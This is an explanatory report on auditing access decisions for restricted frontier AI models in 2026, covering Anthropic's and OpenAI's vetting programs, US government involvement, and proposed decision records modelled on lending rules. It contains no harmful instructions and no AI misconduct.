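# Auditing who gets access to restricted frontier AI models

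## What an audit of access decisions examines

An audit of access decisions is an outside examination of how an AI developer or a government chooses who may use a restricted AI model. These choices became important in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Anthropic gave the model only to organizations it chose, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software and widely used open-source code before attackers had comparable tools. OpenAI also vets the people who get its most permissive cybersecurity models, and in June 2026 the US government began approving customers as well.

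The twelve launch partners of Glasswing included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but not Zscaler and SentinelOne, which also sell security software. Fortune (2026) had named all four among the companies whose shares fell when news of the Mythos model leaked in March. Zscaler may not have asked for access, or Anthropic may have turned it down, for a good reason or a bad one. It may also have got access without being named. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) records that Anthropic admitted more than 40 further organizations at the launch and about 150 more in June without publishing their names. To find out what happened, an auditor would need to see Zscaler's application file, if there is one, because no test of Mythos could show it.

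### The terms

An access program is the scheme a developer or government uses to receive and decide on access requests. Examples include Glasswing and the program described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which offers security professionals three tiers of access, each with its own permitted uses and entry requirements.

An access decision is any decision to grant, deny, limit, change or withdraw someone's use of a restricted model or capability. Withdrawals are easy to forget. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that after a US export order shut down newer versions of Mythos in June 2026, the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept the preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. An auditor would want to know whether the order's wording,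 the version each organization held, or somebody's judgement at Anthropic caused that difference.

A denial is a negative access decision, such as a letter telling a security firm that it may not join. In a model refusal, by contrast, the model declines to answer a prompt from someone who already has access. Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model regardless of who asked, so nobody had made a decision about the person. A silent restriction, which is an undisclosed limit on what a user can do with a model, falls between the two. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives the example of Fable 5 at launch, when it also downgraded, without notice, requests that looked like attempts to train a smaller model on its answers. Anthropic apologized and made the downgrade visible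 two days later.

Wrongful grants and wrongful denials are both judged against the program's own criteria. For example, a program might admit only firms that have at least two years' experience defending other companies' networks and a named officer responsible for the account. Admitting a firm founded eight months ago would be a wrongful grant, even if the firm never did any harm. Rejecting a firm with five years' experience and a named officer because its website looked thin would be a wrongful denial. If a firm met every criterion and then attacked somebody, the grant was still correct, and the fault is probably in the criteria.

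Favoritism is better treatment of some applicants because of a factor that should not influence the decision, such as whether an applicant is a large customer, an investor, a rival or a critic. The imaginary program would show favoritism if it waived the two-year rule for a firm that one of the developer's investors owns. Real cases are harder to judge. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, and both were launch partners of Glasswing. They also run cloud services on which a large part of the economy depends, so any sensible list of defenders would have included them. The list would look the same whether Anthropic picked them for their software or for their money. To tell which, an auditor would have to see how Anthropic treated an equally important applicant that held no stake.

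### Two different objects

A model evaluation tests what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Such evaluations have produced good evidence about Mythos Preview. Mosk reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier, and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. Evaluators need access to the model to produce results like these. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a scheme in which even the lowest level of access for outsiders includes an interface for querying the model, saved versions of it, a variant that does not decline requests, its written reasoning, and a way to switch its input and output filters on and off.

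An audit of access decisions checks whether the program followed its stated rules when it granted or refused access. Few of the tools used to audit models help with this. For each decision, the auditor needs the request, the evidence behind it, the criteria in force at the time and the reviewer's reasons. Proposals for auditing AI companies, such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), also cover a developer's safety and security practices, and an audit of this kind could include access decisions.

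A program can pass an audit of its access decisions and fail an evaluation of its safeguards, or the reverse. Three days after Fable 5 came out, Amazon told White House officials about a way around its safeguards, according to the Stimson Center. Even if Anthropic had chosen every user of the restricted Mythos model carefully, a flaw in the public version might still have given other people some of the same abilities. A program could also pass every model evaluation, with working filters and no stolen passwords, while its reviewers approved a big customer that failed the criteria and kept a qualified competitor waiting for months.

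The fairness of the access rules is a separate question from whether a decision followed them. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China and Russia from using any of its models, so an auditor who found that Anthropic had turned away Huawei would have to mark the decision correct, even if the rule seemed unfair. African organizations are a less clear case. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) states that no African entity is inside the Mythos program and attributes this to "a sovereign decision made by a private United States company". Because most participants' names are unpublished, outsiders cannot confirm that no African entity is included, or tell whether Anthropic had a rule, made a series of separate denials, or never received a request. An audit of decisions could distinguish these three possibilities, but it would be much less useful for judging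 whether a rule that excluded a continent was fair.

### From access governance to defenders first

The idea that access needs governing predates Mythos. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called developers' procedures for such decisions "ad hoc, opaque" and short of evidence. They pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining criteria for who counts as trusted. They proposed a published "Responsible Access Policy" with tests of what a model can do under each form of access, an assessment of the risks of each category of user, and advance commitments about when to grant or revoke access. They wanted outsiders to be able to audit and contest these policies.

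A month later, in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) named the subject "model access governance" and defined it as the study of which groups should have what kind of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. They warned that loose access makes misuse easier, and that a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it for download. They also warned that tight access holds back useful applications, delays safety research and concentrates power. These are roughly the policy-level harms of wrongly granting or denying access.

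It matters whether an audit examines the general rules for access or individual decisions. Kembery and Reed proposed a grid that matches groups of users (governments, trusted auditors, the research community, the public) with forms of access. Such a grid can show that researchers may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). A reviewer still has to judge whether a particular applicant is a researcher, and that discretion leaves room for favoritism.

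Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, added that making a model available does not make it usable. Their example was a Meta model that anyone could download but that needed at least $200,000 worth of chips to run. For an auditor, this means that a grant of access may be of little use to the person who receives it. In the same year, discussion turned to cybersecurity and "differential access", the proposal that developers should deliberately give defenders powerful tools before others get them. Under this proposal, fewer people would get access to more dangerous capabilities, and priority would go to defenders who can handle the model safely and on whom many others depend. Glasswing looks much like a strict version of that proposal.

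All this work concerns policies. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of individual access decisions. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) comes closest, examining the public terms of programs that give academics access to frontier AI. Of the ten programs that met its inclusion criteria, nine stated who was eligible, but six did not say how long access lasted and seven reported no measure of use or results. An auditor would check decisions against published terms, so these gaps are a bad sign, but terms alone cannot show whether anybody followed them.

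### Does a private company owe anyone an account?

The case for outside scrutiny starts with the value of access. Mosk compared Glasswing firms mainly with Chinese technology firms that could not join. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but this overstates the improvement because the number of exploited flaws stayed the same while the total grew. The gain in flaws found and fixed is better supported, but its exact size is uncertain because Anthropic picked the firms and Chinese firms disclose under different rules.

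The launch also affected independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies and had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved to other companies' software. A denial can affect people who never applied, such as the customers of a software firm that was refused access.

Developers have more than one motive when they decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also reported that selective access lets both companies keep hacking tools from criminals while earning money from the tools ahead of possible stock market listings. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson had already warned that companies may lack the incentive to govern access well when doing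 so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says that a closed model leaves defense dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". It presents OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as a more open alternative. That program is more open, but it also involves thousands of small decisions that nobody outside the company sees.

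One objection is that a private company may choose its customers. Anthropic built Mythos, would take the blame for its misuse, and did not have to offer it to anyone. If it had to explain every denial, it might become more cautious and admit only well-known applicants, and impostors would learn from detailed reasons what to write on the form. The restriction may also be short-lived. When Anthropic described its expansion of Glasswing, it said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Even the Stimson Center, which wants access restrictions scrutinized for their effect on democratic accountability, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

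Much of the objection does not apply to the audit described here, because the company still chooses who gets access. The audit compares its decisions with rules that the company wrote. A developer that wants to favor its biggest customers can say so in its criteria and accept the criticism. It cannot reasonably announce a public purpose and then select on some other basis. The page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, for example, gives its purpose as securing "the world's most critical software". Banks and employers are mostly private too, and in many countries the law lets outsiders test how they choose, which shows that outsiders can examine private choices without taking them over. But those laws protect people from discrimination by race or sex, for example, and no such law protects a startup or a critic of Anthropic, so the comparison does not show that AI companies already have a legal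 duty to allow outside examination.

Access decisions are no longer purely private. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. When a company and a government are both involved in a denial, the applicant may not know whom to ask about it. Mosk observes that even a company's own restriction works like an export control, in that it allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines.

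The US security clearance process answers the worry about secrecy. In March 2026, an administrative judge denied a contractor's employee access to classified information in a written decision that set out the history of the case and the guideline at issue, which concerned drug use (Hogan, 2026). The applicant had received a statement of reasons ten months earlier. So a government can explain a sensitive denial, and a second person can review it. But the process took almost 17 months from application to decision, longer than Anthropic expected its lead to last. At that speed, full hearings for every applicant would be useless. An auditor who reads a sample of past case files in confidence avoids most of the delay and most of the risk of teaching impostors how to pass, but comes too late for many of the people who were wrongly turned away.

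An audit of access decisions would have to borrow its methods, mostly from three older practices. In fair-lending examinations, bank supervisors compare the files of similar borrowers who got different answers and look for a legitimate reason for the difference. Audits of hiring algorithms compare how often applicants from different groups get through a screening tool. In reviews of privileged computer access, an organization regularly checks who holds powerful rights on its systems, such as administrator accounts, and removes the rights of those who no longer need them.

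## How access is granted and denied in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic run the main access programs, and what a grant provides varies by program. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave participants a model that nobody else could use. Most applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already pay for the company's models. A grant loosens the safeguards, so the models refuse fewer of their requests to reverse-engineer malware or test whether a flaw is exploitable. Some tiers also include models that ordinary customers cannot get.

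### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak started in February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to vet people as well as prompts because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might come from a programmer planning to fix them or a thief planning to exploit them. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only program.

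OpenAI's Daybreak now has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and a physical security key on their account before the identity check begins, and OpenAI turns down anyone under 18. Companies apply from inside the product. Any employee may start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI's enterprise form, *Request Daybreak Access*, includes a question about whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one.

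OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor could easily favor a famous security firm over a hospital's three-person security team. OpenAI publishes neither a threshold for it nor a target time for decisions. It tells customers that a purchase "alone" does not guarantee access, which leaves open whether a purchase helps.

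In August, OpenAI stated on its help page that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that its support staff could not change or explain a rejected applicant's result. On the same page, it apologized to some individual Blue users who had lost access because of a fault in its verification process. By late November, OpenAI had dropped the ban on retries. Applicants may now try again if the verification system offers another attempt, but OpenAI does not explain when it will. Support staff still cannot override a decision or describe the checks behind it, and the page contains no appeal procedure.

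OpenAI tells users more when they lose access because their account settings no longer qualify. It says which requirement changed, and they can fix the problem and go through verification again. OpenAI therefore explains its mechanical decisions, which hardly need an audit, but not the ones that involve judgement. There is a case for treating the two groups differently, since an impostor learns a lot from hearing which document looked false and little from hearing that a security key is missing.

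A successful applicant may also get less than expected. Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but has no effect on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where users need Red access for the same benefit. When the new models arrived, people with Blue access therefore no longer had reduced refusals on the newest models, although nobody had reviewed their cases. An audit that counted only individual grants and denials would miss this change.

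### Project Glasswing

Anthropic published a rationale for Glasswing access more than a set of criteria. When it added about 150 organizations in June, it wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for "most partners" a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization also had to meet security requirements before receiving the model. An auditor would want to see those estimates and would look first at the partners outside that majority.

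The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organizations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had also received access. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates, so it does not obviously meet a test based on how much damage an attack on its code could cause. Anthropic probably had another reason for admitting it, possibly a good one, but that reason is not in the announcement.

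Anthropic expanded the program after several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not say whether the existing partners had any influence over which of their competitors joined. The June announcement also includes no application process, decision timeline or appeal process.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, without requiring them to seek approval again for current models. The company now tells new applicants that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for that tier. A power company admitted to Glasswing because so many people depend on it could therefore hold the top tier on grounds that would not qualify a power company applying today.

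### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has changed the rules of this program at least twice since July. In the summer the program had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days for decisions, linked to an appeal form, and stated that "we expect to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". In October Anthropic introduced three tiers and a target of seven business days, and the program's new page had no appeals section. By early December the targets differed by tier, and Anthropic was telling rejected applicants that they could apply again after seven days.

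Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot to include a certificate more than one whom Anthropic misjudged, because nobody has to review whether the first decision was wrong. Anthropic can therefore approve someone it wrongly denied without learning that the denial was a mistake.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed five grounds that could leave an organization without access:

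1. Its main business falls outside defense.
2. Anthropic cannot confirm who it is and what it does.
3. It operates in a legal or political environment where somebody might divert the capabilities or compel it to hand over access.
4. It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, in which case Anthropic is "more cautious".
5. It applied for a tier whose requirements it does not meet.

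The third ground for denial could exclude a whole country without naming it. By early December, the list of grounds was no longer on the page. An auditor examining an October denial would have to use the October grounds and ask whether reviewers still apply them.

Anthropic's evidence requirements are much more specific than OpenAI's. Suppose a five-person penetration testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, wants Red Team Access, the middle tier. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December, the firm could qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a recognized testing accreditation. Without one, it would need a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications,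 and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months. It would also have to attest to security controls, including background checks.

Anthropic aims to decide on such applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for the lowest tier, Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. Even full approval would cover only work on the firm's own systems. The firm's whole business is client work, and using the model for that requires a second approval, for a "managed service", which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week.

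Defense Access is easier to get than Specialized Access. Individuals such as independent researchers can apply with a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Specialized Access has no target response time. Applicants must show that they have authority to test vital systems such as power grids and describe what they cannot do in the middle tier. Anthropic reviews every case "in collaboration with the US government".

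Outsiders hear mostly about approvals. For example, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a security company that was given access. Fintable published its acceptance email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (Anthropic, 2026), in which Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". A firm that Anthropic turned down has little reason to publish the rejection, so even a thorough collection of public cases would be a poor sample of the program's decisions.

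Some customers can use Mythos without applying to the program. Anthropic announced in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, that customers on its Enterprise plan could scan their code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product. Their use of the model is restricted, but their contract gives them part of the access that a vetted defender has to apply for.

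### Biology programs

OpenAI has three routes for biologists. The most capable model is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for life sciences research and offers to eligible institutions as a preview. OpenAI's form, *Request access*, sets out three principles. The institution should do legitimate research with clear public benefit. The institution should also have misconduct reporting, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. Finally, it should give access only to staff with a defined and approved need. The contact person then passes a government ID check. OpenAI tells applicants that this is a limited release and that those it cannot admit now may be eligible later. A laboratory that gets this answer cannot tell whether it failed one of the principles or OpenAI had already given out enough places.

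The second route loosens restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to prove its identity and show a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". This is easy for a university but may be harder for a new startup that has changed its plans.

The third, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to existing customers. It is for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI", which ask their account representatives for an application. OpenAI states this condition openly, so it is not favoritism under the program's own rules, but a public health institute without a contract has no way to apply and therefore cannot be denied.

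Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program as well, and through it vetted researchers can get the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2.

### How the US government came to share the choice

The government's involvement began informally. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, an early White House intervention over Mythos had no specific legal authority or fixed threshold behind it. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so risked worsening its already bad relationship with the administration.

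President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners.

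The order's only guidance on that selection is its purpose, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Just Security, a legal forum, pointed out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long early access lasts or when anyone else may have the model. Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing and included a standard clause that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that failed to become a trusted partner could not sue under it.

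Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the directive to general concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a perceived flaw in the safeguards. The government lifted the controls at the end of June. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page with a timeline of the Mythos models, Anthropic says it restored Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations, following the US government's approval", so meeting the company's own criteria was no longer enough to get access.

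OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release while Anthropic's models were still offline. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Accounts differ on who chose the first users. OpenAI wrote of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI chose them and then informed officials. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, said the federal government had vetted the users, and Quartz (2026) called the result a "state-curated access list". The difference matters for an audit because OpenAI's files should contain the reasons for leaving a company out if OpenAI chose the users, but if officials chose them, OpenAI may never have known the reasons.

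According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, on July 8 the government gave the go-ahead for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited preview began. An appeal against exclusion from the preview could have helped only if it was decided very quickly.

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases of this kind. One of its sources said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would let the White House decide which companies get new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

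The denial is hard to reconcile with the case of Mythos 5, since Anthropic itself wrote of the government's approval. It may be narrowly accurate, because the June order is voluntary and a company formally makes each release. CNBC's claims about future partner lists rest on anonymous sources and deserve more caution than the export controls, which nobody disputes. Anthropic's account of Specialized Access is better evidence that officials take part in decisions about individual applicants, although "collaboration" could mean anything from vetoing applicants to just talking with the company.

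Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. It remained so in mid-October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Companies still badly want to be trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now", although the rules for getting it are unknown outside the administration.

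### Complaints about who was left out

Some companies had already read the framework while a coalition from left and right was pressing for its publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these were the big companies, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Companies that know the rules can prepare for them, so developers who had to guess start at a disadvantage even if officials treat everyone identically.

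The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until a US review was complete, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This is as much an access decision as denying access to a security firm, and it also delays independent testing of the models.

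The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries about political favoritism. In its hypothetical examples, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee, or delays one developer's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has occurred, but without published criteria or a list of members, the administration would also find it hard to prove that there had been no such favoritism.

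Independent researchers had no access to Mythos in the spring but can now get Mythos models through Defense Access. They still cannot use them for exploit development, because Anthropic allows that only under Red Team Access, which is limited to organizations. OpenAI also reserves Daybreak Red for organizations.

### Where discretion enters

The table compares the programs as of early December 2026. "None published" refers only to public rules, and a company may well tell applicants more in private.

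| Program | Who decides | Published criteria | Reasons given for a denial | Appeal or second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use, value to cybersecurity; account security for individuals | Support staff give no details of the checks | Another attempt if the system offers one |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Same general factors; organizations only; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | As for Blue | As for Blue |
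| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, after work with the US government and others | Catastrophic effect of an attack; security requirements | None published | None published |
| Defense Access | Anthropic | Identity, description of security work, basic security controls | No promise of reasons | Reapply after seven days |
| Red Team Access | Anthropic | Evidence list for each type of organization; stricter controls | No promise of reasons | Reapply after seven days |
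| Specialized Access | Anthropic with the US government | Authority to test vital systems; a need that Red Team Access cannot meet | No promise of reasons | Reapply after seven days |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Public benefit, governance, security | No promise of reasons | Possible access later |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI | Identity; research that fits the institution's mission | None published | None published |
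| Life Science Research Special Access | OpenAI | Service agreement, biosafety and security controls, intended use | None published | None published |
| US trusted-partner list | Government and developers, in unclear shares | None beyond the order's general purpose | None published | None published |

OpenAI's account representatives can exercise some discretion before anyone reads an application, because they can send the special access form quickly to one institution and slowly to another. The delay would not show up as a denial. OpenAI also says that some individuals may have Daybreak Red "as an exception", although individuals cannot apply for it, and does not explain who makes these exceptions or why. Since no published rule governs the exceptions, they are an obvious place to look for favoritism, but they may have an ordinary explanation, such as researchers keeping access from an earlier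 program.

Reviewers also have discretion in applying the criteria. Anthropic publishes a list of evidence for Red Team Access but warns that matching it "doesn't guarantee approval". If the five-person testing firm submits every item and Anthropic still refuses, the refusal is wrongful only if the published list is complete. Anthropic presumably has fuller internal criteria, and an auditor who could not see them would struggle to call any denial in this tier a mistake.

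Delays are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the statistics as denials. An organization that applies for a high tier may receive a lower one and wait months while Anthropic considers the rest of the request. Anthropic does not state whether it reviews applications in the order they arrive. Moving a large customer to the front of the queue would be favoritism even if every applicant eventually got the right decision.

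The companies differ in how freely they can withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it should at least be able to point to a violation. OpenAI's terms for biology research are broader, allowing it to suspend or terminate access to preserve the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". Those terms might allow OpenAI to cut off a laboratory because it had started working with a competitor.

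The government's discretion is the least visible. For Specialized Access, Anthropic has not published what officials look at or who makes the final decision when officials and its reviewers disagree.

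## What has to be recorded about each request

An auditor could learn who made the final decision on a Specialized Access application only if someone at Anthropic or in the government recorded it. The auditor also needs a list of all requests. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests and its staff turn down 100 of them in phone calls they never document. The auditor can sample only the other 900, and may find that reviewers handled every sampled request correctly even if staff used the calls to turn away competitors.

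### The decision record

The record below is for an invented firm, Corvane Security, which applied to the imaginary program described earlier. That program requires a named officer and two years' experience, but in this example it has two tiers, and the experience rule applies only to the Advanced tier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request number | 04417 |
| Applicant | Corvane Security, 14 employees |
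| Relationships (hidden from the reviewer) | Parent company is a large customer; no investment; not a competitor |
| Route | Web form |
| Tier sought | Advanced |
| Evidence | Client contract running since January 2025; named officer |
| Criteria in force | Version 3, August 15, 2026 |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 12 |
| Outside intervention | September 8: account manager emailed to ask for a quick answer, mentioning the parent's contract renewal |
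| Outcome | Advanced denied; Standard granted for one year, for the firm's own systems; firm may reapply |
| Reason code | A1, less than two years' experience. "Only contract supplied covers 20 months." |
| Dates | Received September 3; complete September 5; decided and recorded September 10; applicant told September 11 |
| Later changes | October 6: firm sent an older contract, from 2023. October 8: Reviewer 7 granted Advanced |

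Reviewer 12 was right to deny access to the Advanced tier given the evidence in the file. An auditor can confirm this because the record identifies the version of the criteria that applied in September. If the developer had kept only its current rules, and had since cut the minimum to one year, the denial would look wrong. The denial was still correct even though the request was approved in October, because the firm had not yet sent the older contract when the reviewer denied it. The developer should therefore add the new outcome to the record without replacing the old one.

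The account manager's email is probably the entry most likely to be missing from a real file. The email did not get Corvane the tier it wanted, but the firm received an answer six days after completing its application, and an auditor would compare that with the usual wait. In a program that involves officials, the same field would show whether they vetoed an applicant, gave an opinion or only received the applicant's name.

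Relationships that should not affect a decision still have to be recorded, so that auditors can check whether they did. Similarly, US mortgage lenders report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex because nobody can test for discrimination without that information.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) counts a field as necessary if a reader needs it to explain the decision, tell what it permits, work through it again or challenge it. Without the version of the criteria, for example, nobody could work through Corvane's case again. But filling in every field is not enough. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, each with a single defect, and ran an automatic format check on them. The check caught every deleted mandatory field but none of the other defects. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank.

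The reviewer should write down the reasons for a decision when making it. US courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and Brandes notes that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. This rule does not bind AI companies, but a developer that waits for a complaint before writing down its reasons can likewise pick whichever ones look best.

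### What lenders have to record

Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders keep a register of mortgage applications that includes those that never led to a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* covers applications that the lender denied or closed as incomplete, that the applicant withdrew, and that the lender approved but the applicant did not accept. Each entry has a unique number, the date of the application and the date of the outcome. The number may not contain anything that directly identifies the applicant. A similar restriction would help an AI developer share its list of access requests with an auditor before handing over names.

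An access program could copy most of this, with three changes. When a bank offers a smaller loan than the applicant wanted and the applicant declines, the bank reports a denial of the original request. If the applicant agrees to go ahead with the smaller loan, the bank reports only the outcome of that offer. An access register should record both the denial of the original request and the outcome of the smaller offer, because a firm that asks for the Advanced tier and accepts Standard still did not get what it asked for.

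Lenders also leave pending applications out of the register until the year they decide them. Mortgage applicants usually get an answer eventually, but an AI developer can leave a request open until the model is obsolete. The access register should therefore show open requests and how long each has waited.

The third change is that an access program should record a reason for each approval as well as each denial, and the reason for an approval should name the evidence that qualified the applicant. Lenders generally report up to four principal reasons for a denial and none for an approval. That is sensible if the main worry is applicants wrongly turned away, but favoritism also includes approving a friend who failed the criteria.

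A separate regulation covers the adverse-action notice, which a US lender sends to an applicant it has turned down. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. The lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not cite missing paperwork if it had enough information to decide. If software scores an application and a person then judges it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

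These notices don't have to reveal much. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had moved too recently. A developer worried about impostors could likewise write "client references". An honest firm would then know what to improve, while a fake one would learn much less than if the developer said it had called the reference and nobody there had heard of the firm.

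### Reason codes that mean something

A fixed set of reason codes lets an auditor count how often each reason occurs. The European Union's experience shows how easily such codes become useless. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain decisions to remove or restrict users' content or accounts, and to send these statements of reasons to a public database, as *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes.

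*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) analyzed 131 million of the database's statements from November 2023 and concluded that its structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. More than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026). That would matter less if platforms said which term the user had broken, but they rarely use the optional fields for detail, and earlier studies reviewed in the same paper found much of the free text formulaic.

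Part of the problem is that the list of categories includes "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which has subcategories, such as age restrictions and prohibited goods, that other categories also cover. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can always give this vague answer truthfully. Ranucci and colleagues had a language model sort 31 services' policies into the categories, and it often put them in this one. A human annotator seldom agreed with those classifications, so the overlap in the official list is better evidence of the problem.

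Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the figure may not be exact. The database also has no field for how to challenge a decision, although platforms must tell users this.

Each code for an access decision should correspond to one criterion. The last of Anthropic's five October grounds, that an applicant does not meet the requirements of the tier, would make a poor code because it could cover almost anything. It should be split into the individual requirements, such as certifications, client references or security controls. Some codes should cover reasons unrelated to the applicant's merits, such as a lack of places or a government objection. Reviewers will still need an "other" code, but they should have to explain each use of it,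 and the auditor should read every explanation.

### Requests that never reach the list

Some organizations get access without applying. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic chose the launch partners itself. A developer that invites organizations should record each invitation as a grant, and also record the organizations it considered but did not invite. Otherwise the auditor can't compare the organizations that got access with those that were passed over.

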